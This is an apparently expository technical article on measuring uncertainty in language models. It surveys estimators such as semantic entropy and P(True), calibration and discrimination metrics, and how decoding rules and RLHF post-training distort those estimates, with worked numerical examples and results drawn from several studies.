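# Decoding inconsistency and RLHF opacity as obstacles to measuring uncertainty in language models

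## What it means to measure a language model's uncertainty

Uncertainty quantification for large language models is the attempt to estimate numerically how likely a model's answer is to be right. These models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the wording does little to help a reader tell them apart. With a reliable estimate, a clinic could send doubtful diagnoses to a specialist, and a company could use extra computing only on the questions its model tends to get wrong. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) implemented close to thirty methods for producing such estimates in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*.

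Most measures of a language model's uncertainty use the probabilities the model computes as it writes, the text it produces, or both. The probabilities and the text both depend on more than what the model has learned about the question. The text varies with the procedure that picks the words and the hardware that runs the model. The probabilities mean something different after a developer trains the model further to give answers that people like.

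### From next tokens to whole answers

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that often run to three or four characters. At each position the network computes a raw score $z_w$ (a logit) for every token $w$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Decoding turns next-token probabilities into text. It picks one token and appends it, and the network then runs again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after a temperature setting has sharpened them (below 1) or flattened them (above 1).

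Each probability is conditional on all the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is a product over its $L$ tokens:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of 0.684, the product of the three. This product shrinks quickly as answers get longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and a hundred give about 0.00003, even though each token is just as probable in the longer answer.

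This product is the chance that the model writes exactly this string. Nothing in the formula measures whether the string is true. Any tendency for probable strings to be true comes from the model's training, and different training can remove it.

### Confidence in one answer, uncertainty over all of them

*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes confidence, $C(x, s)$, from uncertainty, $U(x)$. Confidence is a score for how likely a particular answer $s$ to the question $x$ is to be right. Uncertainty is how spread out the model's possible answers to the question are, so it doesn't depend on which answer the model gives.

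Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and assigns a probability of 0.9 to Canberra and 0.1 to Sydney. Its uncertainty is low, but it will answer Sydney in about one run in ten, and a good confidence score for that answer should be low. Liu and colleagues point out that this combination of low uncertainty and low confidence matters little in ordinary classification, where the system always reports its top choice. It is common in generated text because the output is usually drawn at random from the model's probabilities.

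A model's confidence in its best answer captures only part of its uncertainty, because it leaves out how the remaining probability is spread over other answers. Suppose one model splits its probability evenly between two answers, while another puts 0.5 on one answer and 0.01 on each of fifty others. Both have a confidence of 0.5 in their top answer, but the entropy, which is the standard measure of spread, is 0.69 for the first and 2.65 for the second (with natural logarithms, as throughout). Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* that much of the field uses "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably, and they do the same for simplicity.

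Neither quantity is the same as error. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of twenty sampled replies, six name acetaminophen, twelve name ibuprofen and two are wrong. The model is right 90 per cent of the time, but a score that counts agreeing replies gives acetaminophen 0.3. Wang and colleagues built 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six correct answers, to measure this effect. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rose from 48.0 per cent on one-answer questions to 61.7 per cent on six-answer questions, while its average agreement score fell from 51.3 to 35.9. The fall in agreement was nearly three times as large as for the 8-billion-parameter model of the same family. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger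 model can produce more of the correct answers and alternates among them.

The opposite mismatch also happens. *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (Beigi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) observes that models give confident answers to questions that have no definite answer, such as exactly how much a watermelon weighs.

### Six estimators

The cheapest estimate is the **sequence log-probability**, the logarithm of the product above:

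$$\log P(s \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Many researchers divide the sum by $L$ so that long answers don't score badly just for being long. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) interpret this as assuming that longer answers are on average no more uncertain than shorter ones, which is sometimes false. Without the division, sequence probability works well on short answers. Vashurin and colleagues graded estimators by how much answer quality improves as the system rejects the most uncertain outputs, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect. Sequence probability scored 0.71 on outputs one or two characters long and 0.26 on outputs above 210 characters. A score that compares the meanings of several sampled answers got 0.64 and 0.63 for the same two groups.

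Mean token entropy uses the alternatives as well as the tokens the model actually wrote. At each position it takes the entropy of the entire next-token distribution, and then, as *LM-Polygraph* (2023) defines it, averages over the answer:

$$\bar{H}(s) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} H_i, \qquad H_i = -\sum_{w} p(w \mid s_{<i}, x)\,\log p(w \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

It fits neither concept exactly, because it measures spread but only along one answer. It also rises when the model has several ways to phrase the same fact, which is no reason for doubt.

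Sampled agreement drops the probabilities and asks the question repeatedly. If the $n$ replies are $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and $\bar{r}$ is the most common one, the score, in the form that *Mirror-Consistency* (2024) uses, is

$$\text{Agree}(\bar{r}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(r_i = \bar{r})$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Free-text answers have to be matched by meaning. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a typical procedure, which is to draw ten answers at temperature 1, have another language model group the equivalent ones, and take the share in the largest group. If that group contains six of the ten answers, the result is 0.6.

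*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports correlations between agreement and correctness for twelve combinations of model and test. All were positive and none exceeded 0.6. In one comparison, when at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time. Agreement is therefore some evidence of correctness, but a rule that accepts every high-agreement answer would let through many errors.

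Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, applies the same grouping to the measurement of spread. It takes three steps. Sample several answers. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other in the context of the question. Then add up the probabilities inside each group $c$ and compute the entropy over groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

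Kuhn and colleagues illustrate semantic entropy with a question about the capital of France. If the model assigns probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London", the entropy over strings is 0.94. Grouping the two Paris answers, which have the same meaning, lowers the entropy to 0.33.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added a discrete version for models that do not expose probabilities. It estimates $P(c \mid x)$ as the share of samples that land in group $c$. Discrete semantic entropy can differ even when agreement is the same. With agreement at 0.6, ten answers have an entropy of 0.90 if they fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, and 1.23 if they fall into groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1.

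The method's weak point is the grouping. Farquhar and colleagues show a case in which it separated replies of "1998" from replies of "1 October 1998" and so measured uncertainty where there was probably none. They also state a deeper limit, which is that semantic entropy catches answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. A model that has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time gets an entropy of zero.

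P(True) is the model's own probability that its answer is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, first let the model answer. They then showed it the question, the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False, and read off the probability of "(A)" as the next token:

$$C_{\text{True}}(x, s) = p(\text{(A)} \mid x, s, \text{true-or-false prompt})$$

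Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was useful at separating its correct answers from its incorrect ones when the prompt included worked examples. Without examples, its scores were poorly calibrated and typically close to 50 per cent. Scale and prompting seem to matter a good deal. Vashurin and colleagues found P(True) mostly no better than chance on two base models (models trained only to predict the next token of text) with 7 and 12 billion parameters.

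Verbalised confidence is the number or phrase, such as "fairly sure", that a model gives when the prompt asks how confident it is. The score is taken directly from the reply, so "80%" becomes 0.8. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested the 2023 versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude and found that these stated numbers were typically better calibrated than the models' own token probabilities, which are themselves poorly calibrated in some settings. Shorinwa and colleagues report that stated values mostly lie between 80 and 100 per cent, often in multiples of five. Vashurin and colleagues found that verbalised scores did worse than sampling methods on trivia and conversational questions but better on multiple choice, where a one-letter answer leaves little room for samples to differ.

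The access a model's owner grants determines which methods an outsider can use. None of the six methods requires the weights, the model's internal parameters, but some others do, such as classifiers that predict from the network's internal activations whether an answer is correct.

| Estimator | What it scores | Access it needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | Confidence | Log-probability of each token in the answer | None |
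| Mean token entropy | Uncertainty, along one answer | Full next-token distribution at each position | None |
| Sampled agreement | Confidence | Repeated samples, text only | Often ten answers, plus grouping |
| Semantic entropy | Uncertainty | Repeated samples with log-probabilities; text only for the discrete version | Often ten answers, plus grouping |
| P(True) | Confidence | Log-probability of one token in a second reply | One short run |
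| Verbalised confidence | Confidence | Text only | None, or one short run |

### Calibration and discrimination

A score can be good in two different ways. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as perfect when, for every value $p$ between 0 and 1,

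$$\mathbb{P}(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Of a hundred answers with confidence 0.8, eighty should be right. With a finite test set hardly any two answers share exactly the same score, so the usual measure sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and compares averages. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

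Here $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of right answers in the bin and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ the mean confidence. Zero is best.

Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones by confidence, whatever the exact scores are. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Farquhar and colleagues interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Across thirty pairings of model and task, their semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.70 for P(True).

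The two properties can come apart completely. Take ten answers, six right and four wrong, with these scores:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Right? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

There are $6 \times 4 = 24$ ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher score in all of them, so AUROC is 1. With ten equal bins between 0 and 1, all ten answers fall into the top bin, where mean confidence is 0.952 and accuracy is 0.6, so ECE is 0.352. A user who took the scores at face value would expect about one error in twenty answers, but the actual rate is eight in twenty.

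Anyone with some labelled answers can fix this miscalibration. A cut-off between 0.94 and 0.95 separates the right answers from the wrong ones, so mapping scores above it to 1 and scores below it to 0 brings ECE to zero on these ten answers. Poor ranking is harder to fix. If every answer gets a score of 0.6, calibration is perfect, but AUROC is 0.5 and the score cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

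ECE also depends on how the answers are divided into bins. Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of answers in each bin rather than making the bins equally wide. With two bins of five answers each, the example's ECE becomes 0.378. Comparisons between papers that bin differently therefore need some care.

The Brier score avoids bins by taking the mean squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It mixes calibration with discrimination. The ten answers have a Brier score of 0.34. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 yields a better score, 0.24, even though a constant can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a single summary number can hide the property a user needs.

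All these measures judge one printed answer at a time. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, argue that users often want something else, namely how often the model would get this question right if it answered many times. They call that the expected accuracy:

$$\mu(x) = \mathbb{P}_{s \sim f(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[s \text{ is correct}\bigr]$$

The subscript means that the answers come from the model's own sampling distribution $f$. Yang and colleagues prove that the squared error of a question-level score $c$ against single answers splits into two parts, its squared error against $\mu$ and the variance of correctness from run to run:

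$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c - \text{correct})^2\bigr] = (c - \mu)^2 + \mu(1 - \mu)$$

If a model gets a question right half the time, a score of 0.5 describes the model exactly, yet its Brier score on single answers is 0.25, all of it due to run-to-run variance. Since $\mu$ is defined over a sampling distribution, changing the temperature can change the true value of $\mu$ as well as the estimate of it.

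### Training stages and two assumptions

The probabilities in all these formulas result from several rounds of training. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, producing a base model. All later training is called post-training. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on example requests paired with good replies.

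Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Raters sometimes disagree, and Beigi and colleagues count that inconsistency as a distinct source of uncertainty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of judgement but trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known result or a program passes its tests.

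Two obstacles keep these methods from giving a trustworthy estimate. One is decoding inconsistency, which Liu and colleagues list among the reasons older methods struggle with language models. Sampled agreement and semantic entropy rest on the assumption that repeated answers vary only because the model is unsure. But an operator can change how much the answers vary by changing the decoding settings, without changing anything the model has learned. Under greedy decoding, ten runs should give ten identical answers, so agreement is 1 on every question, including those the model gets wrong. In practice, rounding and server load can still alter the output when the prompt, model and settings stay fixed, and that variation has nothing to do with the question.

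The other obstacle is post-training, especially RLHF. Sequence log-probability, token entropy and P(True) assume that probability tracks correctness. Pretraining partly supports this assumption because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text. Preference training instead rewards preferred responses, and outsiders rarely know which preferences were used or what the probabilities were beforehand. Sampling has the same problem because it draws from the altered probabilities. Ten matching answers from a commercial model may reflect knowledge, or a training process that made the alternatives improbable without making the answer any more likely to be true.

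## How the decoding rule changes the estimate

Most systems offer two decoding settings, temperature and top-p. Both change the probabilities used to sample the next token, and a three-token example shows how each affects measured uncertainty.

### Temperature and top-p

Temperature, written $T$, divides every logit before the softmax. In the standard form, which *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also uses, the adjusted probability of a token $w$ is

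$$p_T(w) = \frac{e^{z_w/T}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/T}} = \frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/T}}$$

The second expression needs only the unadjusted probabilities $p(w)$, because dividing the logits by $T$ amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling.

Top-p truncation, also called nucleus sampling, discards the unlikely tail. It ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set $V_p$ of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and rescales them to sum to one:

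$$p_{\text{top-}p}(w) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(w)}{\sum_{v \in V_p} p(v)} & \text{if } w \in V_p \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Top-k truncation is similar but keeps a fixed number of tokens, $k$.

Suppose a model gives three candidate tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), depends on the setting:

| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C | Entropy |
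|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.04 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.64 |

The model is the same in all four rows. If each token is a complete answer, the share of samples that say A will settle near the figure in its column, so sampled agreement can be anything from 0.47 to 0.78 depending on a setting the operator chooses. At extreme temperatures, entropy no longer depends on the probabilities the model assigns. Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, note that entropy goes to zero as the temperature approaches zero, and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size as the temperature grows without limit. For a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, that maximum is 11.8 nats for every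 question.

The entropy also depends on whether the top-p set must reach $p$ or exceed it, and on whether temperature is applied before or after top-p. Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025), in *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, describe the set as the smallest whose total *exceeds* $p$. A and B add up to exactly 0.9, so on that wording token C stays in and the entropy is back at 0.90. If reaching 0.9 is enough, applying temperature 2 before top-p 0.9 keeps all three tokens and gives 1.04, while applying top-p first removes C and gives 0.68.

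Temperature never reorders the candidates at a given position, so it can't make a model prefer an answer that it ranks second. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compared fine-tuning with sampling at seven temperatures between 0.5 and 5 on twelve models. Even with the best temperature picked for each prompt after the fact, ten of the twelve untuned models had a larger error than both of their fine-tuned versions. For most of the models, the share of valid outputs held steady up to a temperature of 1.5 and collapsed above it.

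### Log-probabilities before and after the adjustment

A service that returns log-probabilities can compute them from either the raw or the adjusted logits. In the example, token A has a log-probability of −0.51 on the raw logits and −0.25 after a temperature of 0.5 is applied. According to Moslonka and colleagues, vLLM (a widely used program for running models) and OpenAI's programming interface typically return the raw values, regardless of the temperature used to sample the token. They see this as an advantage, since an entropy computed from raw values stays meaningful even at a very low temperature.

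Even with raw values, the decoding rule affects the estimate because it determines which tokens get a score. Over many draws in the example, the raw log-probability of the drawn token averages −0.69 at temperature 0.5, −0.90 at temperature 1 and −1.09 at temperature 2. Under greedy decoding it is always −0.51. Raw entropy at a single position doesn't depend on which token is chosen there, but entropy at the next position does, because the chosen token becomes part of the text the model is continuing.

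A threshold set under one decoding rule therefore can't be applied to scores computed under another. Suppose a clinic sends answers to a specialist when their entropy exceeds 0.75, a threshold it tuned at temperature 1. The answer to the example question goes to the specialist. If the clinic's supplier then computes entropy after applying a temperature of 0.5 or a top-p of 0.9, the clinic no longer sends that answer for review.

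In general, no table can convert the top answer's probability at one temperature to its probability at another, because the result also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. For example, one question might have two answers with probabilities 0.60 and 0.40, while another has a top answer at 0.55 and nine others at 0.05 each. At temperature 1, the first question has the higher top probability. At temperature 0.5, its top probability rises to 0.69, but the second question's rises to 0.93, because squaring the probabilities and renormalizing leaves the nine small ones with little weight. This reverses the ranking of the two questions, so changing the temperature can alter discrimination as well as calibration.

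Flips may well be the exception in practice, but how often they happen is an empirical question. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that rescaling token probabilities improved meaning-based scores at every sample size between 5 and 25, and that most of the improvement was in calibration.

### Rules that search or compare

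Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it can miss a sentence that is more probable overall. To avoid this, beam search keeps several partial answers, often three to seven, extends each one, and retains those with the highest total log-probability. A variant, diverse beam search, penalises candidates that resemble each other.

Contrastive search discourages repetition. Among the $k$ most probable tokens it picks the one that maximises

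$$(1-\alpha)\,p(w \mid s_{<i}, x) \;-\; \alpha \max_{j} \, \text{sim}(h_w, h_j)$$

where $h_w$ is the network's internal vector for the candidate, $h_j$ is the vector for an earlier token, and sim is their similarity. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Contrastive decoding runs a small "amateur" model alongside the main one. It filters out implausible tokens, then scores each remaining token $w$ by $(1-\beta)z^{\text{main}}_w - \beta z^{\text{amateur}}_w$. The subtraction is meant to favour tokens that reflect knowledge found only in the larger model. The resulting scores are not those of either model, and there is no obvious reason why they should track the chance that the output is correct.

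### Nine rules on four tasks

In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) provide the most direct test of how these rules affect uncertainty estimates. They ran three preference-trained models (Llama2-7B-Chat, Llama3-8B-RLHF and Zephyr-7B-β) with up to nine deterministic rules. The tasks were trivia questions (TriviaQA), one-sentence news summaries (XSum), German-to-English translation (WMT19) and programming (HumanEval). For each output they computed the sequence log-probability and the mean token entropy.

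Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio, which grades a score, as Vashurin and colleagues did, by how much average quality improves as a system rejects the most uncertain outputs. It compares the area under that quality curve with the area an oracle would get by rejecting the worst outputs first:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area when rejecting by uncertainty}}{\text{area when rejecting by true quality}}$$

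The ratio is multiplied by 100, so a perfect score is 100. It is negative when good outputs get higher uncertainty than bad ones, and it can be negative only if both areas measure the gain over random rejection. Unlike AUROC, it works with graded quality scores, so it suits translation and summarization.

The table gives part of the results for sequence log-probability. The last column averages seven scores, because Hashimoto and colleagues graded summaries in two ways and translations in three. Their printed averages for Llama 2 don't match the individual scores, so the column uses the mean of those scores.

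| Model | Rule | Trivia | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Translation (COMET) | Code | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Greedy | 63.0 | 14.4 | 46.5 | −11.0 | 24.6 |
| | Beam search | 63.6 | 14.1 | 52.9 | −24.5 | 23.5 |
| | Contrastive search | 63.7 | 17.6 | 42.0 | −10.0 | 24.5 |
| | Contrastive decoding | 16.0 | 7.2 | 54.2 | −7.2 | 24.1 |
| Llama3-8B-RLHF | Greedy | 20.8 | 15.2 | 82.3 | −30.8 | 23.6 |
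| | Beam search | 22.9 | 38.3 | 48.1 | −38.9 | 14.0 |
| | Contrastive search | 16.9 | 16.4 | 84.9 | −28.3 | 24.0 |
| | Contrastive decoding | 17.8 | −9.2 | −57.1 | −51.4 | −19.1 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | Greedy | 64.9 | 11.8 | 81.7 | −27.4 | 30.5 |
| | Beam search | 53.3 | 10.5 | 80.9 | −35.4 | 26.5 |
| | Contrastive search | 65.2 | 12.2 | 86.0 | −27.6 | 31.4 |

Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that contrastive search gives the best estimates on average, followed by greedy decoding. They suggest that repetition makes a model overconfident, and they found that contrastive search produced the least repetition. But its lead is only 0.4 points on Llama 3 and 1.0 on Zephyr, and greedy decoding is marginally ahead on Llama 2 when the mean is recomputed. The programming test has only 164 problems, and its sampling error alone moves a seven-score average by about a point. They also tuned the strength of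 contrastive search's repetition penalty for each task and quality measure, while greedy decoding has nothing to tune. A cautious reading is that contrastive search is about as good as greedy decoding and possibly a little better.

The damage from a badly matched decoding rule is much larger and harder to attribute to noise. Beam search cut Llama 3's average from 23.6 to 14.0, and from 22.4 to 4.2 when token entropy was the score. Contrastive decoding made Llama 3's translation scores worse than random rejection. With Llama 2, it beat greedy decoding on translation but did far worse on trivia. These results seem to depend heavily on the choice of amateur model.

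Differences between tasks are even larger. Under greedy decoding, Zephyr's score ranges from 82 on translation to −27 on code. A user who rejected Zephyr's least probable programs would, on average, discard the better ones. No decoding rule in the study raised its code score above zero.

The raw scores show the threshold problem on real data. On trivia, Llama 2's average negative log-probability was 8.4 under greedy decoding, 17.4 under contrastive search, 25.0 under beam search and 1,752 under diverse beam search. Beam search looks for more probable answers, so one would expect a lower score than under greedy decoding. Hashimoto and colleagues attribute the shift to the search procedures altering the distribution. Self-Logits Evolution Decoding, which adjusts the logits using earlier layers of the network, averaged −1,721. A negative log-probability cannot be below zero, so this score can't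 be the answer's negative log-probability.

Hashimoto and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3 8B at different stages of post-training. Beam search gave good estimates in more cases with the supervised version than with the RLHF version. They attribute this to RLHF making token probabilities more extreme, so that beam search can assign low uncertainty to poor outputs. Compared with the supervised version, the RLHF version had a lower ratio on trivia and tended to have a higher one on translation. A DPO version improved on the supervised version in fewer cases than the RLHF version did. The DPO version came from a different project, so the training data may explain some of that difference.

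They saw no general sign that RLHF harms the estimates. But the prediction-rejection ratio depends only on how the estimates are ranked. A model could become badly overconfident on every answer and still get the same score, so this result doesn't show how RLHF affects calibration.

### Decoding that changes which answers appear

Estimators that compare several answers have an extra weakness, because the decoding rule can determine how different those answers are. Foodeei and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 500 reading-comprehension questions (SQuAD), 500 news summaries and 164 programming problems. Their baseline drew ten answers at temperature 0.4 and top-p 0.9. Chain-of-thought decoding instead started ten branches from different first tokens and continued each one, since a model sometimes reasons step by step after a first token it would rarely choose.

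| Task | Rule | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Baseline | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| | Chain-of-thought decoding | 0.88 | 1.53 |
| Summaries | Baseline | 0.39 | 1.01 |
| | Chain-of-thought decoding | 0.32 | 1.63 |
| | Speculative sampling | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| Code | Baseline | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| | Chain-of-thought decoding | 0.40 | 0.71 |

On reading comprehension, semantic entropy nearly quadrupled, while the share of exactly correct answers fell slightly, from 27.6 to 24.3 per cent. The formula for semantic entropy assumes that the answers are a fair sample from the model's distribution. Forcing ten different openings violates that assumption, so the increase does not reflect a fourfold rise in the model's uncertainty.

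On summaries and code, semantic entropy rose while predictive entropy, a token-level measure, fell. Foodeei and colleagues take this as a sign that structured exploration makes a model both more diverse and more confident. They also report that the chance of a correct program within two attempts rose from 34 to 51 per cent. Some of that gain comes from formatting, since indentation errors fell from 165 to 6, which accounts for more than half of the total drop in errors. The more useful result for measuring uncertainty is that changing only the decoding moved two standard scores in opposite directions, so whether the model seemed more or less sure would have depended on which score a user checked.

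Speculative sampling speeds up generation. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together, accepting or replacing each so that the output follows exactly the large model's own distribution. In theory, it should leave every uncertainty estimate unchanged. But in the summary experiment, predictive entropy fell from 0.39 to 0.31, too large a drop to be due to chance with 500 articles. The most likely cause is a difference in implementation, perhaps in the length and repetition penalties that the baseline used. If so, an operator who turns on a speed-up could unintentionally change the estimates.

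### Separating decoding from the input and the model

If decoding contributes to measured uncertainty, it would be useful to know how much. Surveys have begun to treat it as a separate category, and Liu and colleagues list "decoding stochasticity" among the sources of uncertainty particular to language models. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds that existing schemes largely agree on three origins of uncertainty (the input, the model and the output), but that most estimators return a single number and so can't show which of them is responsible.

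The most explicit scheme comes from Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, who write generation as

$$y = f_{\text{decoding}}\bigl(P_{\mathcal{V}}(x, \theta)\bigr)$$

The input $x$ and the parameters $\theta$ produce token distributions $P_{\mathcal{V}}$ over the vocabulary, and the decoding process $f_{\text{decoding}}$ turns these into the answer $y$. Randomness can enter through the input, the parameters, the token distributions or the decoding process. Ou and colleagues classify sequence probability and mean token entropy as measures of token-level uncertainty, most methods that compare samples as measures of decoding uncertainty, and semantic entropy as a measure of both. But disagreement between sampled answers reflects both sources, because sampling supplies the random draws and how often they disagree depends on the token probabilities.

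One way to pull them apart is to disturb the model itself. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, add small random noise to the weights of the attention layers, which produces a set of slightly different copies of the model. For each token they average the copies' distributions into $\bar{p}$ and split its entropy:

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}[\bar{p}]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[\mathcal{H}[p_\theta]\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{the remainder}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

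The aleatoric part is the average of the copies' entropies and represents randomness that more data wouldn't remove. The epistemic part measures how much the copies disagree and represents uncertainty about the model's parameters. Suppose one copy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5 each. The averaged probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, which have an entropy of 0.61. The copies' entropies average 0.51, so the epistemic part is 0.10.

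Zhang and colleagues then varied the decoding temperature of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The aleatoric part rose markedly with temperature, while the epistemic part hardly changed. The scores remained at least as good at separating right from wrong solutions. This is encouraging because it suggests that part of the uncertainty estimate might stay stable when decoding settings change.

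The definition doesn't guarantee this stability, though. In the two-token example, applying temperature to both copies' distributions gives an epistemic part of 0.19 at temperature 0.5 and 0.03 at temperature 2. The stability is therefore an empirical finding about small perturbations of one small model on one set of problems. The method also needs access to the model's weights.

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, take a different route and vary one thing at a time. For the input, they have another model write five paraphrases of the question and answer each one greedily. For knowledge, they fine-tune the model five times with different random seeds, using small add-on weights, and compare the greedy answers. For decoding, they draw five answers at temperature 0.7 from the unchanged model. In all three cases the score is semantic entropy. Its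 AUROC for predicting wrong answers was:

| Task | Model | Input | Knowledge | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

On trivia, variation between samples best predicted failure for the smaller model, while sensitivity to wording did so for the larger one. Combining the two scores worked better than using either alone. The failure rate was 17 per cent when both were low and 83 per cent when both were high. The knowledge score predicted failure no better than chance, perhaps because five lightly tuned copies of one model are too similar to differ on facts. On mathematics, most scores were nearly useless, and for two of Gemma's, higher scores went with fewer failures.

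Taparia and colleagues also report that sampling rules revealed errors much better than greedy decoding or beam search. This is partly a result of the setup, since five greedy runs should produce the same answer and therefore an entropy of zero. They say the three scores don't add up to a total, because an ambiguous question also makes samples vary more. So the method can help decide whether to rephrase the question or change the sampling, but it can't measure what share of the uncertainty is due to decoding.

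### Is a free choice a source of uncertainty?

A natural objection is that the decoding rule isn't a source of uncertainty, because the operator chooses it and knows exactly what it is. Anyone who dislikes the variation can switch to greedy decoding. On this view, choosing a rule is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which doesn't affect how hot something is.

There is evidence for this objection. When Hashimoto and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.8 to 1.2 and top-p 0.9 on Llama 2, the prediction-rejection ratio for sequence log-probability stayed within half a point of greedy decoding's 31.2 (an average over fewer tasks than the one above). Yang and colleagues compared three temperatures across three models and three datasets. Expected accuracy, the share of repeated attempts a model gets right, was stable for whole datasets and broadly stable for single questions, and so were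 their evaluations of confidence scores. A system can also sample at a high temperature to measure uncertainty and still give its final answer at a low one, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) points out. Most of that paper's baseline estimators did best near a temperature of 1.

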